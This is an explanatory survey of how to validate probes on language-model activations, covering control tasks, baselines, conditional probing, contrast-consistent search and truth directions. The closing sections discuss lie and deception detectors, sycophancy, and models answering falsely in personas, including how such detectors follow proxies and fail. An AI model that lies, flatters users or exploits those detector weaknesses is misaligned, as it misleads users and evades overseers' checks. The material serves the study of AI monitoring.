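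In sub-clausal negation, "not" applies to only part of the clause. "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed" entails that she felt betrayed, so a system that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction gets it wrong. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) tests this with 258 sentence pairs built from 48 premises. A version of RoBERTa with extra training on negation labelled every pair correctly for only 14 of the premises. It was wrong on 56% of pairs with phrases such as "not all" or "not one", and on 42% of those with phrases such as "not unattractive". Phrases like "not unattractive" are difficult because the two negations do not fully cancel out, so someone described that way may be only moderately attractive.

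### A recipe for a negation set

If a researcher creates contradictions by adding "not" to true sentences, negation will predict the label, as it did to a lesser extent in SNLI. The following steps avoid this.

1. Choose antonyms with no middle ground, such as "open" and "closed", and write both with and without "not". Pair each sentence with two premises that reverse its label:

| Second sentence | After "The door stands open" | After "The door is shut" |
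|---|---|---|
| The door is open. | entailment | contradiction |
| The door is not open. | contradiction | entailment |
| The door is closed. | contradiction | entailment |
| The door is not closed. | entailment | contradiction |

Both of the faulty detectors described above would score 50% on these eight pairs.

2. Cross the label with word overlap, as Frias did, by including agreements and contradictions that reuse the premise's words and others that use new ones.
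3. Write a second group with charged adjectives such as "good" and "bad", and report it separately. Have people label these pairs, since soup that is "not good" may be merely average.
4. Add double, affixal and sub-clausal negations, and spread each type evenly over the labels. In the sub-clausal set, adding or deleting a negation made up 32% of the edits used to write contradictions, 27% for entailments and 33% for neutral pairs.
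5. Check the finished set with word counts and a hypothesis-only classifier, then have someone else write a second set. One of Frias's attempts to repair the similarity check reached a balanced accuracy of 75% on the first set of rewritten instructions but only 53% on a set written separately.

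## Controls for a probe that seems to find the relation

A probe needs further checks because training can give it an ability that the researcher hoped to find in the language model. Even when the ability comes from the model's activations, the probe may be detecting sentiment rather than the relation. The best-known control for probes deals only with what the training contributes, so sentiment needs separate controls.

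### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that labels parts of speech has found grammar in the activations or has just memorized which words are nouns. Their control task keeps the same sentences and the same 45 labels but gives each word in the vocabulary a random label. If "cat" happens to get "verb", every "cat" in the training and test data counts as a verb. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They define

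selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes label parts of speech equally well. But the network with 1,000 hidden units learns arbitrary labels almost as easily as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

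*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) disputes this reasoning. It argues that if a probe can learn the task from the activations, the activations contain the information, and that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave a misleading ranking. Its own method got 74.48% of random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control accuracy may depend partly on how well the activations identify each word, not only on how much the probe can memorize.

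Selectivity is still in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to track 12 properties, such as part of speech and word frequency, through the training of two Pythia models. Words recur throughout the paper's data, so memorization is a real risk.

### Why random labels don't rule out sentiment

Random labels have no connection with the relation or with sentiment, so a probe that relies on either one does badly on the control task.

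Suppose a probe responds only to the tone of the second sentence in the 1,000 invented pairs from the first section, and scores 80% on the real labels. For the control, the researcher tosses a coin to label each second sentence "contradiction" or "agreement". By chance, one label will be slightly more common among the 500 negative sentences, and one will be among the 500 positive sentences, so the probe can get about 52% right on its training set. Its selectivity is then 80 − 52 = 28 points, a little higher than that of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, although it has learned nothing about contradiction.

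On new sentences, the probe loses even those two points. Memorizing labels helps in Hewitt and Liang's task because most words in the test set also occur in the training set. Whole sentences rarely recur, and no probe can predict a random label for a sentence it has never seen. Control accuracy is therefore about 50% for every probe, and selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus 50 points.

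*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much a random control can differ from a more relevant one. It trained probes to identify which of ten emotions a description conveys.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the initial token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Classifier that sees only the words | 54.6% |
| Best probe, on layer 11 | 63.6% |

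The best probe beat the shuffled-label control by 53 points but the word classifier by only 9, so most of its accuracy didn't require anything the model's layers computed.

Random labels are still useful for catching mistakes in the experiment. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that if a probe beats chance on them, information has leaked from the test data into training, usually through how the researcher scaled or split the data.

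### Baselines that see only the proxy

A more relevant control is to train a classifier on the suspected proxy and compare it with the probe. For lexical polarity, the usual choice is TF-IDF, which counts how often each word occurs in a text and scales down the counts of words that occur in most texts. A simple classifier then learns one weight per word.

A weak baseline makes any probe look good, so researchers should try several baselines. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) used four for a probe that predicts whether a prompt is unsafe. One used single words, one used single words plus adjacent pairs, one used sequences of three to five characters, and one used only prompt length. The paper trained and tested all four on the same splits as the probe, then compared the probe with the best one, the character classifier.

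In some tasks, a word-based classifier does so well that a probe can add little. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that one reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-based classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. The amount of training data can also affect the comparison. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-based classifier's AUROC for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000.

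A word-based classifier isn't enough to rule out sentiment, because it misses the tone of phrases such as "not bad". The researcher should also train a classifier on a sentiment score alone, and ideally take that score from human ratings. If the score comes from a crude tool, a probe can beat the baseline just by detecting sentiment more accurately. In the invented pairs, where the true tone predicts 80% of the labels, a tool that gets the tone right for 85% of the sentences in each group predicts only

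0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71%

A probe that detected tone perfectly would beat this baseline by nine points without having found anything else.

Beating a good baseline also doesn't establish what the probe has found. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, showed that a word's activation contains a lot of information about exactly which words surround it, so a probe might learn its task from neighbouring words. They argue that strong baselines help estimate how hard a task is to learn, but cannot show what linguistic structure the activations contain.

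### Measuring what the activations add

Measuring a probe's gain by subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can hide useful information. Suppose one number in the activations is +2 for contradictions with a positive tone, −2 for agreements with a negative tone, and 0 for the other 800 invented pairs. A linear probe on this number gets all 200 conflict items right but must give the same answer for the other 800, so it scores 60%. That is 20 points below the tone baseline, although the number contains exactly the information that tone lacks.

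Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes:

conditional gain = performance(baseline and activations) − performance(baseline alone)

In the example, tone is +1 for negative sentences and −1 for positive ones. Adding tone to the number from the activations gives a positive total for every contradiction and a negative total for every agreement, so the combined probe scores 100%. The conditional gain is 20 points.

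Hewitt and colleagues used word identity as their baseline. With plain subtraction, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa. Conditional probing showed that only the part available from the word itself faded, while the part that depended on context remained available much deeper in the network. For sentiment, the two methods showed the same pattern.

A conditional gain over sentiment shows that the activations contain information beyond sentiment that helps predict the label. It doesn't show that the original probe uses that information, because the combined probe is a new classifier.

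Hewitt and colleagues measure performance in bits, which reflect a classifier's confidence as well as its answers. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. A probability of 50% costs 1 bit, 80% costs 0.32 and 20% costs 2.32. Labelling the 1,000 invented pairs by pure guessing therefore costs 1,000 bits. A classifier that gives 80% to whichever label the tone suggests averages

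0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72 bits

or about 720 bits in total. The activations add something only if including them brings the cost below that.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also count the cost of learning the rule. In their "online code", a sender transmits the labels in blocks to someone who already has the activations. The first block of t₁ labels costs the same as guessing among K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat:

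total cost = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels, given the probe trained so far)

If the labels follow a simple pattern, the probe finds it early and the remaining blocks take few bits to encode. On ELMo's first layer, real part-of-speech labels took 96 kilobits to encode and random ones took 515, even though the probe's accuracy differed by only 5.6 points (97.5% on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones).

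Contradiction labels can have a short code just because they follow sentiment, which is a simple pattern too. A researcher who uses description length to rule out sentiment therefore has to compare the labels' code length given sentiment alone with their code length given both sentiment and activations. Hewitt and colleagues note that conditional probing works with this measure.

Braun proposes a tougher comparison, between the probe and the strongest classifier a researcher can build from surface features. Braun used a probe to distinguish a benchmark's items from similar new ones, in order to detect whether a language model had seen the benchmark during training. The surface classifier combined the model's initial token embeddings, short character sequences, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities an unrelated model assigned to the text.

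Braun tested the method on simulated data and found that the gain over this kind of baseline was unreliable. The probe could find only surface differences in the data, so the test should have given a false positive about 5% of the time. The rate was 3% when the baseline had 96 features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. A classifier with more features is harder to fit on only a few hundred examples, so the baseline's accuracy dropped from 65% to 57% and the probe looked better in comparison. Braun then compared layers with one another, which cancels out the baseline, but on real models an additional correction was too noisy for the method to give a conclusive result.

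A baseline that uses one sentiment score largely avoids this problem because it has only one weight to learn. Researchers need to be more careful with a large word-based baseline and should check that adding features improves it.

### Control labels that follow the confound

Hewitt and Liang's idea can still help if the control labels depend on the suspected proxy. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for a different confound. They had two language models solve problems step by step, saved the activations at each token, and inserted each activation into a second run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" otherwise.

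A probe could predict these labels well, but activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones. The probe might therefore have learned only to detect an activation's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe:

- In the origin control, all activations at the same position get the same random label. A probe can learn these labels only by working out the position.
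- In the within-position control, the researchers shuffle the real labels among the activations at each position. Each position keeps its success rate, but nothing else about an activation predicts its label.

The table shows the average AUROC over 25 tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

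The success rate at each position therefore explains only a small part of the probes' performance. The method also exposed a failure on a task about judging causes, where the probe for Qwen reached only 0.524 on the real labels, slightly less than on the origin control.

A researcher could adapt the origin control to sentiment by dividing the sentiment scale into 20 narrow bands and giving each band a random label. A high score would show that the probe can detect fine differences in tone. The control would be useless with only two bands, because the labels would either be the same for every sentence or match its tone exactly. Even with 20 bands, the control does not account for how strongly tone and contradiction are correlated in the real data, so it cannot show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from tone.

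Shuffling the real labels within each sentiment class does keep the connection between tone and label. In the invented data, 400 of the 500 negative sentences would still have the label "contradiction", but those 400 would be chosen at random. A probe that relied only on tone would score about 80% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would fall from 28 points to zero. If the activations also contain tone, a probe with 86% accuracy on the real labels would have a selectivity of about 6 points, and a perfect probe would have 20. A researcher with a small test set could easily miss a 6-point difference.

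A positive result on this control shows that the probe has found something besides tone, but the probe may still rely partly on tone. Sorting sentences only into "positive" and "negative" also leaves differences in the strength of sentiment within each group, which narrower sentiment bands would reduce.

### Training on one tone and testing on the other

A researcher can also keep the probe from learning the difference between positive and negative sentences by training it on only one kind. In the invented data, the researcher would train the probe on the 100 agreements and 100 of the contradictions whose second sentence is negative, then test it on pairs whose second sentence is positive. The researcher would then repeat the test, training on positive sentences and testing on negative ones.

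A change of tone could raise or lower all the probe's scores and make the old cut-off useless, so the AUROC among the new sentences is a fairer measure than accuracy. A high AUROC in both directions would mean that the same features separate contradictions from agreements in cheerful and gloomy sentences alike. A low AUROC could mean either that the model represents the relation differently in the two groups or that 200 training pairs are too few.

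Mehrafarin and Konstas ran a similar test by applying each LLaMA probe to tasks it had not been trained on. The average AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.663, so about half of the probes' advantage over chance carried over. The within-position control probes scored only 0.518 on new tasks, so position explains little of what carried over.

Differences in the strength of tone can also defeat this test. If the contradictions in the training set are gloomier than the agreements, the probe may learn to treat gloomier sentences as contradictions. That rule could also work on the positive sentences if the contradictions there are less cheerful. The researcher should therefore match contradictions and agreements for strength of tone within each group, as in the crossed design with two premises.

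### Subtracting the confound from the activations

Residualizing leaves the labels alone and changes the activations. The researcher fits a regression that predicts each activation h from the confound, subtracts the prediction, and trains a probe on what remains:

r = h − predicted h

This can work when sentiment and the relation are correlated but not identical. Suppose an activation is a single number, 1 for contradictions and −1 for agreements, and tone is 1 for negative sentences and −1 for positive ones. In the invented data, their correlation is 0.6, so the regression predicts 0.6 × tone.

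| Pair | Activation | After subtracting 0.6 × tone |
|---|---|---|
| Negative contradiction | 1 | 0.4 |
| Positive contradiction | 1 | 1.6 |
| Positive agreement | −1 | −0.4 |
| Negative agreement | −1 | −1.6 |

The residuals are still above zero for contradictions and below zero for agreements, so a probe can separate them. If the activation had contained only tone, all four residuals would be zero. But if every contradiction in the data were negative and every agreement positive, the residuals would be zero whether or not the activation also contained the relation, because the regression would have removed the relation along with the tone.

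A study of reasoning has exactly this problem. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, investigated whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently. They took 250 problems from each of three datasets and labelled all the problems in a dataset with the kind of reasoning it was designed to test:

| Dataset | Label | Answer options |
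|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | deductive (applying rules) | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge | inductive (generalizing from patterns) | 4 |
| αNLI | abductive (finding the best explanation) | 2 |

At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the label with 100% accuracy. The researchers then residualized the activations on each problem's source dataset, the problem's number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, almost exactly chance. They concluded that the probe had detected only the format of the problems.

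The drop doesn't support that conclusion, because the dataset and the label always coincide. A regression that takes the dataset as input predicts each dataset's average activation. Subtracting this prediction gives all three groups practically the same average, which leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to separate them by. The accuracy would have fallen to chance whether the original difference came from format, vocabulary or reasoning.

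Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the regression may have removed a real signal. They suggest regressing on only the number of options and response length, but leave this to future work. They also report that a probe could identify the dataset with 100% accuracy, but this adds nothing because it is the same classification task with the labels renamed.

One of their other figures appears to be wrong. They report that a classifier given only the number of answer options identified the kind of reasoning 33.3% of the time, no better than guessing. But all 250 problems with two options are abductive, so the classifier should get those right. If it then gave the same answer for all 500 problems with four options, it would get another 250 right, or 500 out of 750 (66.7%). The number of options is therefore a much stronger clue than the paper suggests, but it can't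 explain the whole result, because the probe remained almost perfect when they used only the two datasets with four options.

Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds. The closest description matched the label in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% by chance. With several hundred problems, a gap of nine points is too large to be due to chance, so the written reasoning did differ somewhat between datasets, although Sahoo and colleagues take the result to mean that the model reasons in much the same way on all three.

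They also steered the model by adding the difference between two groups' average activations while it worked on problems it had previously got wrong. It then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% when they added random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the real one, so

p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

The difference is not significant, but the test used at most 15 problems, and 40% of 15 is six correct answers. An experiment this small could easily miss a real effect, so it cannot show that the direction has no role in reasoning.

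The study shows that 100% accuracy is poor evidence that different kinds of reasoning have separate representations when each kind comes from its own dataset. Sahoo and colleagues recommend benchmarks in which all three kinds share a format, number of options and vocabulary. The equivalent for contradiction is a crossed design. If the data contain no conflict items, no analysis of the activations can separate the relation from sentiment.

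### Probes trained without the concept

A probe can also score well without any examples of what it is supposed to detect. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this with ResNet50, a model that classifies images. For a concept such as "horse", they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. They collected images without horses that this probe had wrongly classified as containing one.
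3. They trained a new probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without horses.

The new probe never saw a horse in training. Such probes nevertheless classified 74% of test images correctly across 148 concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for a concept also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that merely tend to accompany the concept.

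The 74% shows how much accuracy accompanying features can produce, but not how much the ordinary probes relied on them. The false positives are, by definition, images the ordinary probe scored highly, so a new probe trained to recognize them will tend to learn a similar direction even if the ordinary probe had found the right concept and its mistakes came from random noise.

A researcher testing a contradiction probe can avoid this circularity by checking the tone of its false positives. If the probe's mistakes were unrelated to tone, about 20% of its false positives in the invented data would be negative, the same share as among all the agreements. The detector with 86% accuracy in the section on crossed designs misclassified 68 agreements as contradictions, and 44 of these (65%) were negative.

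## Probes for truth and the features they followed instead

Several times, one team has trained a probe for truth and reported good accuracy, and another team has then found that the probe followed some other feature. These features have included a random word, a character's opinion, negation and obedience to an instruction.

### Contrast-consistent search

People can label only those statements whose truth they already know, and a probe trained on such labels may learn what people believe and not what is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search or CCS. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. The method has four steps:

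1. Write each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the language model and save the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting which word comes last.
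4. Train a linear probe that turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, with the lowest possible average of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes indecision, since a probe could otherwise reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

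The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better result, so a CCS probe cannot score below 50%.

They tested the method on ten datasets, including film reviews, story endings and entailment. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS can find the truth when a model's answers are wrong comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

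### Any yes-or-no feature can minimize the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it.

Let h be 1 if a question sounds cheerful and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss on every question is

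[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

because either h or 1 − h is always zero. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and it reports only the tone of the question.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Any such probe can be altered to sort the questions into any two groups and keep the same loss, if a symmetric version of the loss is used. Wherever the probe disagrees with the chosen grouping, the alteration replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. If the two probabilities added up to 1.1, they now add up to 0.9, which is equally far from 1, so the first term of the loss is the same. The theorem needs the symmetric version because the original second term depends only on the smaller probability and could change.

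These theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the feature from real activations. That depends on which features stand out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

### "Banana", "Shed" and Alice's opinion

Their main experiments involved classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so sentiment was the target and the proxy was a different feature.

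In one experiment, researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word, while others, which differed only in their random starting values, did not. Two simpler methods that, like CCS, use no labels also detected the added words.

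Reviews are unlikely to end with the word "banana", so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review as positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the sentiment of the review. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. In a topic-sorting experiment, the prompt described Alice's general views without giving her answer. Almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion on texts about companies.

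CCS can find a word even though it appears in both texts of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Suppose one number in the activations is 3 higher for the answer "positive" than for "negative" when the prompt ends in "Banana", but only 1 higher when it ends in "Shed". Step 3 in effect subtracts the average difference, which is 2. That leaves +1 for every "Banana" pair and −1 for every "Shed" pair, which is the kind of yes-or-no feature that minimizes the loss.

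Laurito and colleagues therefore group similar prompts before step 3 and subtract each group's average. If the groups match the two words, nothing is left over in this example. On Mistral-7B, their method raised the average accuracy of CCS on prompts with random words from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained with labels. They could not reproduce the result about Alice's general views in three other models, where CCS did well with or without the change. They also warn that their method cannot separate a model's knowledge from its representation of what a character knows.

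### Negated statements

Training probes on labeled statements doesn't prevent the problem either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30B using true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes did well on new subjects but failed on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." In the first test, five of the six probes were less accurate than chance.

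Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative version of every test statement to the training data, along with 550 negated statements on another subject. The new probes still did poorly, even though their training data included both the relevant facts and examples of negation.

CCS did no better. Linear CCS probes were only 53% to 56% accurate, even though their loss of 0.002 to 0.004 was close to perfect. At two of three layers, probes with a small hidden layer learned to detect which sentence in a pair contained the negation, which step 3 should have prevented.

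Levinstein and Herrmann argue that adding more rules of logic to the loss would not solve the problem. Let x be a statement and let Q mean that most people believe it. Then

P(x and Q) + P(not x, or not Q) = 1

so "true and widely believed" follows the laws of probability as well as "true" does. No test of consistency alone can tell a probe which of these to find.

### One direction for truth and one that flips

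Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated statements by proposing that truth affects activations along two directions. Their term "polarity" refers only to whether a statement contains a negation, not to how positive or negative its words are. If τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, the account is

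activation = average for the topic + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

The general direction t_G separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also separates them, but its sign flips for negated statements.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* gives a simple way to estimate both directions from the average activations of four groups of statements:

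t_A = average(affirmative, true) − average(affirmative, false)

t_N = average(negated, true) − average(negated, false)

t_G is proportional to t_A + t_N

t_P is proportional to t_A − t_N

An invented example shows why a probe trained on affirmative statements fails. Each activation in the example has two numbers, the first along t_G and the second along t_P.

| Statement | Activation | Score along t_A |
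|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (true) | (1, 2) | 10 |
| Paris is in Japan. (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 |
| Paris is not in Japan. (true) | (1, −2) | −6 |
| Paris is not in France. (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 |

Here t_A is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). A probe along this direction classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, because it gives the second number more weight than the first. Adding t_N = (2, −4) to t_A gives (4, 0), a direction that gives no weight to the second number and classifies all four statements correctly.

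Bürger and colleagues built a classifier based on this account, trained it on simple statements, and tested it on lies that a language model told in 52 more realistic scenarios. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, the classifier was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe and 73% for CCS. When a reader asked whether t_G might be a mixture of several features, the researchers replied that they could not rule this out. A mixture could separate true from false statements on the kinds of text they tested and still fail on others.

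### How well the two directions hold up

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* tested the account on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements. On negated statements its AUROC was 0.079, which means it usually scored false statements above true ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

The study also looked for the most prominent direction in the differences between true and false statements, using both affirmative and negated pairs but no labels for negation. The resulting direction was nearly the same as t_P (cosine similarity 0.959) and very different from t_G (0.157). A researcher who assumed that the most prominent difference must be truth would therefore have chosen a direction that flips under negation.

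A good result can also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. Probes began to work on both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers t_G accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

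The result also varies with the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, two for Llama-3.1-8B and none for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, and they tested only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used a layer around 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so a later layer might have given a better result.

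Estimating the direction t_G from both affirmative and negated statements avoids most of this problem. *Social Priors* (2026) did this for Qwen3-32B with statements about cities and Spanish words, and the direction perfectly separated true statements from false ones within each group.

A polarity-aware version of contrast search applies a similar idea without labels. It adds a positive and a negative ending to each sentence in a matched pair, one safe and one harmful, and checks whether the four resulting scores are consistent. The harmful sentences probably also have a more negative tone than the safe ones, so a probe that follows tone could also produce consistent scores.

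Other work questions whether a single direction can cover every kind of truth:

- In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, one direction reached an AUROC of 0.938 on facts the model knew well. On a mixture of two large datasets it reached only 0.638, although an ordinary linear probe on the same activations reached 0.841.
- *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "true" and "false" in 16 models and found that they were not exact opposites.
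- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Training on all the kinds of truth in the study still produced a direction that worked across them.
- Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared a model's truth direction with and without added context. The two were almost unrelated in early layers and became more similar in the middle ones.

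### Eight lie detectors and 15 personas

Context matters most when a language model plays a role, because the role may require false answers. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception on such answers in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026). The eight included one based on earlier work by Bürger, a co-author of the paper.

The experiment used prompts for 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each persona had about 100 yes-or-no questions on which it would disagree with established fact. A conspiracy theorist, for example, had to say whether a film crew staged the 1969 Moon landing. Three language models answered each question twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as the persona. After checking, 1,486 questions remained, giving 8,916 answers.

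The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant. This definition is broad, since an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying in the usual sense. They chose it because a false answer misinforms the user whatever the reason for it.

In this basic version of the test, a probe can work out the label from the system prompt, which tells the model what role to play, because every true answer comes after "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one comes after a persona prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both answers come after the persona prompt, so a probe can no longer use the prompt to tell them apart. The true answer is also less likely than the false one and complies less with the prompt, so a probe that relies on either of these proxies would get the labels backwards.

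They also built three smaller tests in which truth always conflicts with one suspected proxy:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds, the model gives almost all of its probability to the wrong answer.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply need not agree with Nora.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer has the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer has the right ones, "[11]".

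The table shows the AUROC of each probe on Llama 3.3 70B. It has nine rows for the eight earlier probes because the researchers tested two versions of one.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
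| True statements after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| True statements after orders to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive for honesty or deceit | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
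| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: simple statements and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe in the third row fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers followed the same prompt. This could happen because its training data contained only true statements, half after an order to be honest and half after an order to be dishonest. The training data for the horse probe described earlier similarly contained no horses. As with sentiment, measuring this probe's selectivity would not have exposed the fault.

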